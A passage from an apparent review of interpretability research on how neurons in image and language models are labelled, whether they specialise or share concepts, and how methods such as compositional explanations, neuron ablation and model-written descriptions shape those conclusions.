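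### Removing every combination of neurons

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) searched the language model Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One group has six neurons in six different layers, few enough that researchers can test every possible combination. After the word "an", this group raises the probability of words that begin with a vowel. Removing all six neurons changed most predictions substantially, while removing six random neurons changed almost nothing.

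Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts. They kept the other feed-forward neurons in these layers switched off, except for four that are nearly always active. They measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is 0 if the predicted probabilities match the intact model's and grows as they diverge.

| Neurons kept from the group | Average KL divergence |
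|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

Of the six neurons, the one in layer 14 is the most effective on its own, yet the others can replace it almost completely. Removing it together with the neuron in layer 5 does far more damage than the sum of removing each alone. The six therefore behave like spare copies, though unequal ones, a pattern Shilov and colleagues call "redundant voting". Not every group has spares. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

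Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran similar tests on groups of 12 neurons in small language models, but replaced their activations with values from other questions. In one example, a model correctly answered "Scar" to a two-step question about *The Lion King*. When Yavuz set the 12 neurons to their values from a question asking for the film's main character, the model answered "Simba".

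In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. The neurons' effects roughly added up, and such pairs of subsets were most common when the model's confidence was low, so a few neurons were probably enough to change the answer when the choice was close. The subsets were not backups for each other, because a backup would have preserved the original answer.

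Yavuz also found a problem with setting activations to zero. On questions about capital cities, zeroing 12 neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. These neurons were active at nearly the same level for every question, so zeroing them disturbed the model without removing information about any particular city. Bau and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues also zeroed neurons, but this mainly hurt performance on scenes that suited the neurons' labels, which the loss of a constant signal would not explain.

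Shilov's team and Yavuz chose neurons by their effect on the output, but labels describe what neurons respond to. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports an experiment that did start from labels, in a model of gene activity in single cells. It removed pairs of features labelled with the same biological pathway. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of learned features. The median effect of removing both features was 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and for none of the 20 pairs was the joint effect larger than the sum. In the bedroom example, this ratio would be 0.5 for copies that pool their signals, 1 for neurons that divide a concept, and far above 1 for spare copies. The features in each pair seem to have partly overlapping jobs but to be unable to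 replace each other.

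## Does the answer depend on which activations and which concepts are examined?

To label neurons in the image model, Mu and Andreas looked only at the strongest 0.5 per cent of each neuron's activations and described these with a fixed list of 1,105 concepts. Later researchers changed one or the other of these choices on the same kind of network, a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes, and got different labels.

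### Splitting a neuron's activations into five ranges

A neuron that fires strongly for cars may also fire weakly for roads, and a threshold that keeps only the top 0.5 per cent of activations would leave out the response to roads. La Rosa and colleagues developed Clustered Compositional Explanations to describe the weaker firing as well. They sort all of a neuron's non-zero activations over the probing dataset into five groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar values. Each group covers a range of values from τ₁ to τ₂, and its activation mask contains the positions where the activation falls in that range. For each mask, a beam search then finds the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU, so every neuron gets five formulas instead of one. The 2020 method is the special case with a single range, from the 0.5 per cent threshold upwards.

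To make five searches per neuron feasible, La Rosa and colleagues use rectangles drawn around and inside each concept's area to estimate the highest IoU each formula could reach. They then calculate the exact IoU only for promising formulas, about 130 per neuron instead of 40,000. Five ranges is a compromise, since with 10 or 15, several labels repeated from range to range and fewer than 30 per cent were new.

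### Default labels

The table gives the results for each range. The IoU and the share of firing inside the label are averages for the ResNet-18. The last two columns give the share of neurons, in samples of 128 from each network, that have what La Rosa and colleagues call a default label.

| Range | Mean IoU | Firing inside the label | Default labels, ResNet-18 | Default labels, DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
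| 1 (lowest values) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest values) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% | 5% |

In the lowest activation range of the ResNet-18, the best label was usually a union of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", or a mix of colours and something very common, such as "black OR blue OR sky". A few such labels recurred across all the neurons. La Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of label in all five ranges of untrained networks, whose neurons have not learned to respond to anything. They concluded that the search returns these labels by default when activations have no pattern, and they call a range with such a label "unspecialized". Many neurons can therefore share such a label without having any concept in common.

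The IoU formula explains why default labels are so broad. Suppose a mask covers a share p of all positions and a label covers a share q, and the two are unrelated. They overlap on a share pq, so the expected score is

IoU = pq / (p + q − pq)

For any given mask, this score grows with q. A mask that covers a third of all positions would score about 0.05 with a concept that covers 5 per cent of them, and 0.25 with a union of colours that covers half. The search therefore favours very large unions, and the least informative labels have the highest scores in the table. When a mask covers only 0.5 per cent of positions, a label's size adds so little to its score that even a modest real match scores higher than an unrelated label.

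The labels depend on both the size of the masks and the part of the activation range they come from. La Rosa and colleagues varied the threshold for 100 neurons and found that larger masks got more colour labels and fewer object labels. Masks of equal size also got different kinds of label when they came from the top and the bottom of the range.

The results for DenseNet-161 suggest that default labels depend on how close the activations are to zero. The ResNet-18 layer ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so its lowest range lies just above zero. The DenseNet layer has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative, and those near zero fall in the middle range. In that range, 95 per cent of its neurons have a default label.

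Another reason to doubt the noun labels in the language model is that some may be default labels, like "black OR blue OR grey" in the image model. Mu and Andreas counted any activation above zero as firing in the language model, so its masks include the weak activations that they left out of the image analysis. Labelling an untrained copy of the network would help to show how many of the 31 neurons labelled with a singular noun have default labels.

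### From general to specific

At activations above those given default labels, La Rosa and colleagues found what they call progressive specialisation. In layers with a ReLU, lower activations match general concepts, such as buildings or sky, and higher ones match more specific objects. Neuron 455, for example, responds to streets, in more specific settings as its activation rises. The pattern also appears within single images, where weaker activations surround the object that produces the strongest ones.

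The method itself may produce part of this spatial pattern. Interpolating the coarse activation map to the size of the annotations surrounds every peak with intermediate values. A neuron that responded only to cars would then seem to fire weakly on the road around them, and might get "road" as the label for a lower activation range.

Interpolation can't explain similar findings for text. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) describes tokens as falling into more uniform categories the more strongly they activate a neuron. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that many polysemantic neurons in GPT-2 respond to different concepts at different typical strengths, with limited overlap.

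Some neurons in the ResNet-18 respond to unrelated concepts in different activation ranges. Neuron 368, for example, responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons and counted a neuron as polysemantic unless the labels of all its ranges were related. By this test, which they call subjective, about 85 per cent were polysemantic. The other 15 per cent or so, which they call "highly specialized", fired for related concepts at every level. By comparison, Mu and Andreas found that 31 per cent of neurons were polysemantic at the highest activations.

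Many more neurons would fail the stricter test even if weak firing were no more mixed than strong firing. If each of the five ranges had an independent 31 per cent chance of containing unrelated concepts, 84 per cent of neurons (1 − 0.69⁵) would fail in at least one. Real ranges are not independent, so this is only a rough comparison. The figures also depend on how the inspectors treated default labels. Since 93 per cent of neurons have a default label in the lowest range but 15 per cent passed the test, the inspectors must have accepted some of these labels as compatible with the rest.

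### Does weak firing matter to the network?

There is little reason to label weak activations unless they affect the network's answers. La Rosa and colleagues tested whether they do by masking one range of activations at a time. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7 per cent of the ResNet-18's answers, and masking any of the other four changed between 11.6 and 13.8 per cent. Masking only the top 0.5 per cent of activations changed 12.9 per cent of answers, nearly as many as masking the entire highest range.

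In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded, image by image, how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of how wrong its predicted probabilities are. They then ranked the 50,000 images by how strongly they activated the neuron.

| Images that activate the neuron most | Share of the neuron's total effect, all layers | Last group of layers |
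|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10% | 14% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 85% |

An image in the top 100 matters about eight times as much as an average image, but the top 100 together account for only 1.5 per cent of the total effect. That share may understate their importance, because Oikarinen and Weng add up the size of every change, helpful or harmful, including small disturbances on thousands of ordinary images. Zeroing a neuron can cause such disturbances without removing useful information, as Yavuz found in language models.

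Looking only at the top images can hide a neuron's second role. In the ResNet-50, neuron 136 fires most strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. Recent methods could miss the dogs. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a labelling method that uses the top 20 samples for each neuron. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a vision-language model uses the top 20 images to judge whether a neuron is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one visual feature.

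### When the list lacks the right concept

A short list of concepts can force neurons to share labels. The shorter version of the scene annotations has 150 concepts. If each of 512 neurons were labelled with one of these, the average label would cover at least 3.4 neurons, whatever the neurons responded to. The list of 1,105 concepts is long enough to give each neuron its own label, but it may still lack the concepts needed to tell two neurons apart.

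La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, describe an extreme case, a ResNet-50 trained to identify bird species. They first annotated the pictures with a segmentation model, which assigns a concept to every pixel, limited to a fixed set of everyday categories. The word "bird" appeared in every explanation. In the highest activation range, the labels covered 67 per cent of the neurons' firing, but the neurons fired on only 3 per cent of the area the labels covered. The neurons were evidently responding to something more specific than birds in general. When the list of concepts included species, colours and body parts, the mean IoU in this range rose from 0.029 to 0.077.

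A general concept missing from the concept list can instead make similar neurons look different. For example, Mu and Andreas found a vertical-rail detector labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". A second rail detector might fit "cradle OR balcony OR fire escape" slightly better, and would then count as having its own specialism. If the list included "vertical rails", both neurons might get that label.

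However, a more general word isn't always a better description. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to find labels for neurons. For one neuron, the two best labels were "hen" and "feather boa", and the summary label "feathers" scored much lower than either.

The choice of pictures also affects which concepts match. When La Rosa and Gilpin probed the bird network with the annotated scene pictures, one of the best matches was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. That is several times the average for the scene classifier, but pool tables have nothing to do with identifying birds. A high score therefore doesn't show that a concept plays a part in the network's task.

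### The same neurons with a different annotator

La Rosa and Gilpin also tested how much the labels depend on who annotates the pictures. They used an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which can mark any concept a user names. For the ResNet-18, they gave this model the same pictures and list of concepts that the human annotators had used, and kept the five ranges and the limit of three concepts.

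The two sets of explanations shared 86, 91, 82, 70 and 56 per cent of their concepts, from the lowest activation range to the highest. Agreement was probably high in the lower ranges because both searches often returned default labels there. The sets differed most in the highest range, which includes the activations that Mu and Andreas examined.

The new labels were no worse than the human annotations. Their mean IoU in the highest range was 0.079, compared with 0.070. In a survey, 100 people rated how many of each set's concepts appeared where the neuron fired, and both sets scored 3.53 out of 5.

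Some of the differences are trivial, such as "CD player" becoming "video player". La Rosa and Gilpin merged related concepts using WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and checked which concepts appeared in the same pictures. They attribute differences affecting 12 per cent of all concepts to how finely the two annotators divided things. Another 17 per cent of concepts had a replacement that appeared in more than half of the same pictures, while 19 per cent had one that rarely or never appeared in the same pictures.

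This experiment nearly supplies the baseline that the uniqueness count lacks, because the neurons were the same in both cases. But replacing the annotator changes more than resampling the pictures would, so the experiment probably overstates how unstable the 2020 labels are.

Researchers can also improve the concept list after a first round of labelling. Neuron 1 seemed to respond to shop windows, which the list did not include, and its label referred to brand names instead. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the search returned them and the IoU rose. Additions can also affect other labels, because the segmentation model divides every picture among the available concepts. In their experiments, the only other changes were in the concepts that formulas exclude, where several choices worked about equally well.

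For this reason, they ignored exclusions when comparing explanations. The same rule would change the count for Mu and Andreas's language model. At length three, four of the repeated formulas, covering 11 neurons, consist of "the premise contains a noun" followed by two exclusions. All 11 neurons would have the same label, and so would any others whose formulas differed only in their exclusions. But the rule would also reduce "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" to "water OR river", although changing the colour of the water changed the network's answer.

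### Weights instead of a threshold

Oikarinen and Weng avoid the threshold altogether. They predict a neuron's activation on an image x as a weighted sum of concepts:

s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …

Here P(c | x) is the probability that image x shows concept c, taken from existing labels or from a model trained on images and text. Neuron 136, for example, can have a large weight for snow and a smaller one for dogs, so a single explanation covers both strong and weak activations. To choose the concepts, Oikarinen and Weng first fit a weighted sum with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They then add promising concepts one at a time, up to ten, as long as each raises the correlation between predicted and actual activations by more than 0.02.

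For a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes, explanations with about four concepts reached an average correlation of 0.44 with neuron activations on new images, compared with 0.20 for labels from Network Dissection. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in a neuron's activation. The method also averages each neuron's activation over the whole image, which discards where in the image the neuron fires.

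The list of concepts matters, but a longer list isn't always better. For a ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.338 with 1,000 object names, 0.377 with a mixed list of 8,438 concepts and 0.356 with the 20,000 most common English words. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the longest list did worse than the mixed one because it was noisier and lacked some precise object names.

### Do labels still recur?

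None of these three studies counts how often labels recur. La Rosa and colleagues mention a few default labels that repeat across neurons but give no total, though their other figures allow a rough estimate. If 93 per cent of neurons have one of a few default labels in the lowest activation range, not much more than 7 per cent can have a label of their own. Mu and Andreas found that 94 per cent of neurons had their own label when they used the top 0.5 per cent of activations and the same formula length.

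Weighted sums would need a different kind of count, because two neurons will almost never have exactly the same weights. One could instead use cosine similarity, which measures the angle between their lists of weights. Suppose one neuron has weights of 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", and another has 1 and 3. Both might get the formula "dog OR cat", but their cosine similarity is only 0.6. A third neuron with weights of 3 and 1.1 would have a similarity above 0.99 to the first, so the two would count as nearly the same. Oikarinen and Weng do not report such a comparison.

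## Do neurons in large language models specialise or share concepts?

Mu and Andreas's language result covers about 76 neurons in one layer of a small network that compares two sentences, while Llama-3.1-8B, a commonly studied mid-sized language model, has 458,752 neurons. Studies from 2025 and 2026 find both small groups of neurons that support a single task and neurons that serve several related concepts. Most of these studies start from chosen tasks, concepts or neurons, so they don't show how common either kind is.

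### The hidden units of a transformer

Large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens and pass them through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, or MLP, which processes each token separately. The neurons that researchers label are the hidden units of the feed-forward layers. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write the output of such a layer as a sum over its neurons:

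MLP(h) = Σ σ(k_i · h) v_i

Here h is the list of numbers representing the current token, k_i contains the incoming weights of neuron i, σ is a nonlinear function, and v_i contains the outgoing weights. The neuron's activation, σ(k_i · h), depends on how well h matches k_i. The neuron multiplies v_i by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Newer models such as Llama also multiply the activation by a second value, called a gate, so the result can be positive or negative.

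### Descriptions written by another model

A fixed list of concepts is too narrow for general text, so researchers now have a language model describe each neuron in ordinary words. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys these methods. Researchers usually collect the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and ask a model such as GPT-4 what they have in common. The answer might be "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s".

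A second model, the simulator, uses the description to predict how strongly the neuron will fire on each token of a text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Bills and colleagues (2023) described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in this way. Only about 1,000 descriptions, or 0.3 per cent, scored 0.8 or more. A low score may mean that the neuron responds to several unrelated things, that the description is poor, or that the simulator made poor predictions from it.

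Some descriptions also cover a neuron's effect on the output, which the labels for image neurons did not. In *ADAG* (2026), the describing model receives a list of possible next tokens, each with a score from −10 to 10 for how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses it. One neuron can therefore have two descriptions, one of what makes it fire and one of how its firing affects the output.

### Why counting identical descriptions no longer works

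Mu and Andreas could count repeated labels because every label came from the same list of concepts and connectives. Free-text descriptions have no such standard form. Feldhus and Kopf point out that descriptions depend heavily on the prompt and on the model that writes them, and that the same prompt can produce different explanations. Even two identical neurons would usually get differently worded descriptions, so concept uniqueness would be close to 100 per cent in any model.

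*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much descriptions of one neuron can differ. An earlier method described neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B as responding to the names of certain US cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near the name of a university. The paper's own method produced three descriptions of the same neuron: the token "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world.

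Free-text descriptions can also make neurons look more alike than they are. Language models often write them too broadly, so two neurons that respond to different parts of computer code might both get the description "programming terms".

One could instead convert each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and count two descriptions as the same if their lists are similar enough, but the result would depend on the similarity cut-off. A better test would be to swap descriptions between neurons, as with the formulas, and measure how well the simulator still predicts their firing.

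We found no count of how often descriptions repeat across a whole language model, either in exact wording or in similar meaning. The evaluation measures that Feldhus and Kopf list assess the quality of descriptions and don't include such a count.

The closest evidence is a count of neurons that respond to particular tokens, which does not rely on free-text explanations. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) defines a token detector as a neuron that only one to five tokens can trigger, that fires at least 95 per cent of the time when one of those tokens appears, and whose firing is at least 95 per cent due to those tokens. A model with 66 billion parameters had 5,351 such neurons. Most respond to variants of one word, such as versions with and without a capital letter.

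Single-token neurons are about as specialised as a neuron can be, but several may still detect the same token. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons often have many near-duplicates in GPT-2, mostly in the first two layers.

### How many things one neuron responds to

Liu and colleagues designed their method for neurons that a single description cannot cover. GPT-4o writes rough descriptions of the passages that activate a neuron, then splits them into separate conditions. A clustering algorithm groups the conditions by meaning and keeps one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each remaining condition up to five times, using the simulator's scores as feedback.

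They applied the method to four layers in each of three models. The table gives the lowest and highest layer averages. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations after rewriting.

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

These figures probably overstate how many concepts one neuron responds to. Liu and colleagues took the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often, and such neurons are more likely to respond to varied text. The descriptions also overlap. Those of neuron 12085 cover one town, some towns and all towns, which is arguably one concept at three levels of detail. Neuron 8893 in the same layer has six descriptions, all about computer code, and two of them concern the start of a comment.

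The method can also lose a meaning. One of the rough descriptions of neuron 8893 was that it fires when a text mentions calculation, but none of the six final descriptions includes this.

Other neurons have more clearly unrelated meanings. *DUNE* (2026) splits neurons into subunits with narrower responses. It describes three neurons from layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. One responds to web-page styling and conversational prose, another to chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The method divided them into 24, 19 and 24 subunits. These numbers are far higher than the two to five descriptions in *NeuronScope*, so the number of meanings seems to depend heavily on how finely a method divides a neuron's behaviour.

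Shilov and colleagues cite Nick Cammarata's (2026) proposal that much apparent polysemanticity arises when a neuron generalises repeatedly across related patterns. If so, a list of separate descriptions could leave out what connects them, as the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" left out the vertical rails.

How much neurons specialise also depends on the model's design. A mixture-of-experts model divides its feed-forward layers into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in such models are significantly less polysemantic than neurons in standard (dense) models. Each expert receives a narrower range of text, so its neurons may have fewer unrelated things to respond to.

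### Two hundred neurons for choosing a verb

If neurons specialise, a narrow task should need only a few of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used four kinds of sentence, with 300 pairs of each to find the important neurons and 40 new pairs to test them.

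They estimated each neuron's influence on the choice of verb from gradients, which measure how much a small change in activation would change the output. They then kept the most influential neurons, called the circuit, and set all the others to their average activation over the dataset. Let m be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. The measure of success is

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

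where m_full is the value for the intact model and m_none is the value with every neuron set to its average. If the intact model prefers "have" by 5 points, the averaged model by 0 and the circuit by 4.5, faithfulness is 0.9.

About 200 neurons, or 0.04 per cent of the total, gave almost perfect faithfulness. When Arora and colleagues instead set these neurons to their average values and left the rest intact, the model lost nearly all of its preference for the correct verb. There may be fewer than 200 distinct neurons, because a neuron that matters at two words in a sentence counts twice.

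Setting the other neurons to their average activation leaves part of their contribution in place. A neuron that fires equally on every test sentence keeps its usual activation, so the model can still use it to process the sentences. The 200 neurons are therefore the ones that carry the difference between singular and plural. The experiment does not show whether they also have other functions in other kinds of text.

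### Several neurons for "capital"

Arora and colleagues also looked at what the individual neurons in a circuit respond to. They gave 50 questions to the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. One was "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires getting from Dallas to Texas to Austin. For this question, they found 257 influential neurons, then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

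| Group | Neurons | Differences between neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | one specific to English, one multilingual, one for Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | one specific to English, one multilingual, one for statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | one mainly for Houston, one for various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | none given |
| Say a capital | 4 | none given; all four descriptions mention "capital" |
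| Say Austin | 3 | one for words ending in "un" |

Whether these neurons share concepts depends on how specific their labels are, as in the image model. Six labels cover 23 neurons, an average of nearly four each, but several neurons with the same label have clearly different full descriptions. The four "say a capital" neurons are the best candidates for a shared concept, but their descriptions alone can't show whether they are interchangeable.

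The groups affect the answer in the expected way. Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a constant, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state.

Changing the activation of one neuron alone in the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23, made the model name the state instead of the capital in most of the 50 questions. This neuron has a consistent and specific role in these questions. But it had the strongest influence in its group, and the 23 neurons are a hand-picked 9 per cent of the circuit, so they don't show how specific a typical neuron is.

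### Looking for small groups without choosing a task

A search that doesn't start from a chosen task gives a better idea of how common such groups are. Shilov and colleagues recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B for ten million passages of text, and looked for neurons that were influential together unusually often. They found the six neurons for vowels after "an" this way.

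They then tested the groups on another ten million passages. A group counted as explaining part of a prediction if removing it changed the prediction substantially, and if keeping it while removing almost all the other neurons in the same layers changed the prediction little. Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3 per cent of passages, compared with 3 per cent for random groups. Groups of up to 16 neurons were enough for 6.7 per cent.

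Some groups are highly specific. The "an" group passed the test on 20,339 passages, and 99.7 per cent of these ended in the article "an". Another group promotes the word "each" only as part of "each other".

Many groups deal with particular words more than with concepts in the ordinary sense. When an AI model sorted the groups by function, it put 42 per cent under common phrases, 20 per cent under suppressing particular tokens and only 9 per cent under topics such as football. A list of concepts like the one used for the image model would have missed most of these functions.

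For about 90 per cent of passages, the search found no small group of neurons that explained even one layer. Predictions for these passages may depend on many neurons, or the search may have missed the right group. The method also can't show how many groups a neuron belongs to, because each run of the clustering algorithm puts a neuron in only one group. But seventeen neurons were generalists, among the most influential in their layer for more than a fifth of all passages. Shilov and colleagues excluded them from the groups.

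### A shared core for the days of the week

Shafran and colleagues examined whether related concepts use the same neurons. They recorded the activations of a feed-forward layer and arranged them in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They then approximated A as the product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z describes a group of neurons that tend to be active together, with a weight for each neuron. Y gives the strength of each group on each token. These strengths cannot be negative, so the activations are built by adding groups together. The tokens where a group's strength is highest show what it responds to.

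The weekday experiment used 200 sentences about units of time to find a group of neurons for each day, then counted how many of the neurons with the largest weights each pair of groups shared. All seven days shared a core of neurons, and each day also had some of its own. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with Monday to Friday, which shared more among themselves. Groups for other concepts overlapped little with any of the days.

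The researchers then tested what these neurons do in GPT-2 Large. They gave the model the words "I think that", amplified one set of neurons at a time, and measured the change in the model's score for each day's name.

| Neurons amplified | Change for own day | Change for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
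| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared core | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven days | |

The core neurons promote every day about equally, while each day's exclusive neurons raise the score for their own day and lower it for other days in 40 of 42 cases. In the remaining two, Thursday's neurons slightly promote "Wednesday", and Saturday's promote "Sunday". The balance between raising and lowering varies. Tuesday's neurons raise the score for "Tuesday" by only 0.5 but lower every other day by at least 2.2, while Thursday's raise "Thursday" by 4.5 and lower no other day by more than 1.7.

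This is good evidence that many neurons share the concept "day of the week" and that different neurons respond to different days. It is weaker evidence of how many concepts each neuron responds to. A neuron counts as exclusive to Monday if no other day's group includes it, but it could still respond to something unrelated, such as the weather.

The method also fixes the size of the groups in advance. For Llama-3.1-8B, Shafran and colleagues kept the largest 1 per cent of weights in each group, or about 143 of the layer's 14,336 neurons. For GPT-2 they kept 5 per cent. The method therefore couldn't produce a group of only one neuron, though one neuron could have had most of a group's weight.

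A broader test suggests that the pattern seen with weekdays extends to other concepts. Shafran and colleagues used 873 sentences about objects and their parts or materials, and looked for general groups that combined several specific ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 tokens that a general group promoted most included 46 per cent of the top tokens of its specific groups, compared with 5 per cent for unrelated groups. The specific groups promoted almost entirely different tokens from each other.

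Tasks can also share neurons. Shilov and colleagues describe work by Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that add numbers and also help answer questions about hours, months and weekdays. These neurons respond to several concepts if "addition", "months" and "weekdays" are counted separately, but they may respond to only one if the concept is counting forward.

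### From separate languages to shared neurons

Translation gives a clearer case, because "house" and "casa" are different words with the same meaning. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) tested whether the same neurons respond to a concept in different languages, and how this changes during training. They mainly studied BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with published versions from several stages of training, and confirmed the main results on a larger BLOOM model.

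For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", the researchers took 100 to 1,000 English sentences that contained it and 1,000 that did not, and translated them all. They ranked the sentences by how strongly they activated each neuron, and measured how consistently sentences with the concept ranked above those without it. The 500 top-scoring neurons are the concept's "experts" in that language. The overlap between two languages is the share of a concept's 500 experts that appear on both languages' lists.

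Early in training, most experts were specific to one language. The overlap between languages rose during training, until two languages shared on average about 83 of their 500 experts, or a sixth. Two random lists of 500 from the model's roughly 100,000 neurons would share two or three. The overlap was largest in the middle layers. Neurons in the early layers also detected concepts, but more often through the spelling of particular words.

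To test the effect on output, Riemenschneider and Frank set the 500 Spanish experts for a concept to their typical activation on sentences about it, and let the model write freely. The model mostly wrote in Spanish after 10,000 training steps, but by 400,000 it mostly wrote in English, still about the concept. For example, activating the Spanish "earthquake" neurons led it to write an English report of earthquakes in Japan. The neurons seem to have become less tied to Spanish while keeping their meaning.

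So, in this model, training reduces one kind of repetition, in which each language has its own neurons for the same meaning, but five-sixths of the experts still differ between an average pair of languages. The study can't show how many neurons a concept needs, because it fixes every list at 500. It also doesn't test whether an expert for "earthquake" is an expert for other concepts.

Many neurons remain tied to one language. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) finds 269 French-specific neurons and 1,492 Tibetan-specific neurons in Llama-3.1 with the strictest of its five thresholds, and 1,786 and 5,687 with the loosest. Neurons that respond to a language regardless of meaning can thus exist in the same model as neurons that respond to a meaning in any language.

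### Patterns spread over tens of thousands of neurons

Nordfors (2026) makes the strongest claim for shared neurons, in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*. He studied abstract patterns that people recognise in many fields, such as a tipping point, which can describe the collapse of an ecosystem or a deadlock in parliament. His main model was Qwen3.8-27B, which has about 1.1 million neurons.

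Nordfors assigned a set of 40,000 to 53,000 neurons to each pattern and each topic. He gave the model a text, zeroed one of these sets, and asked the model to name the pattern and the topic. In the published examples, the model named a different pattern without the neurons for the tipping-point pattern, but usually still recognised the topic. In two texts, he also zeroed the neurons for the topic, and the model no longer recognised the topic but still named the same pattern. Zeroing the same number of random neurons changed neither answer.

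He reports that very few neurons serve only one pattern or topic and that most contribute to several. This is relevant to both how many concepts a neuron responds to and how many neurons share a concept. Neuron 13,501 in layer 22 is unusually specialised. It responds mostly to tipping points, but also a little to ecology and thermodynamics, where tipping points are common.

Some of this sharing follows from the size of the sets. The model has room for at most 27 sets of 40,000 neurons without overlap, so if it has more than 27 patterns and topics, some neurons must belong to more than one set. Nordfors chose the size by taking the strongest neurons in each layer until they accounted for about half of a pattern's total weight. A stricter cut-off would give smaller sets with less overlap.

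The evidence is also hard to check. Nordfors published the sets of neurons but not the method that produced them. He selected the 14 published examples from a larger set of tests, and says that removing a pattern without affecting the topic was less common in the rest. One of the selected examples also suggests wider damage. Without the tipping-point neurons, the model called a passage about collapsing ecosystems "Ecological Nonsense", and this answer counted as recognising the subject.

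The gap between 200 neurons for verb agreement and more than 40,000 for a tipping point may therefore be due as much to the methods as to the concepts. Arora and colleagues looked for the fewest neurons that could restore the difference between two verb forms, while Nordfors included every neuron needed to reach half of a pattern's weight. If a concept had a few neurons with a large effect and thousands with a small one, the two methods would give very different counts for it. Finding the smallest set of tipping-point neurons whose removal changes the answer would make the comparison fairer.

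## Is the single neuron the right thing to count?

A network may represent a concept as a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across many neurons. The concept then shows up in each of those neurons even though none is a copy of another, so counting neurons with the same label doesn't measure how many detectors the network has. Researchers disagree about how often networks do this. Current evidence suggests that directions matter most for narrow concepts and in early layers, and that many of the directions researchers extract from later layers are single neurons.

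### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three features.

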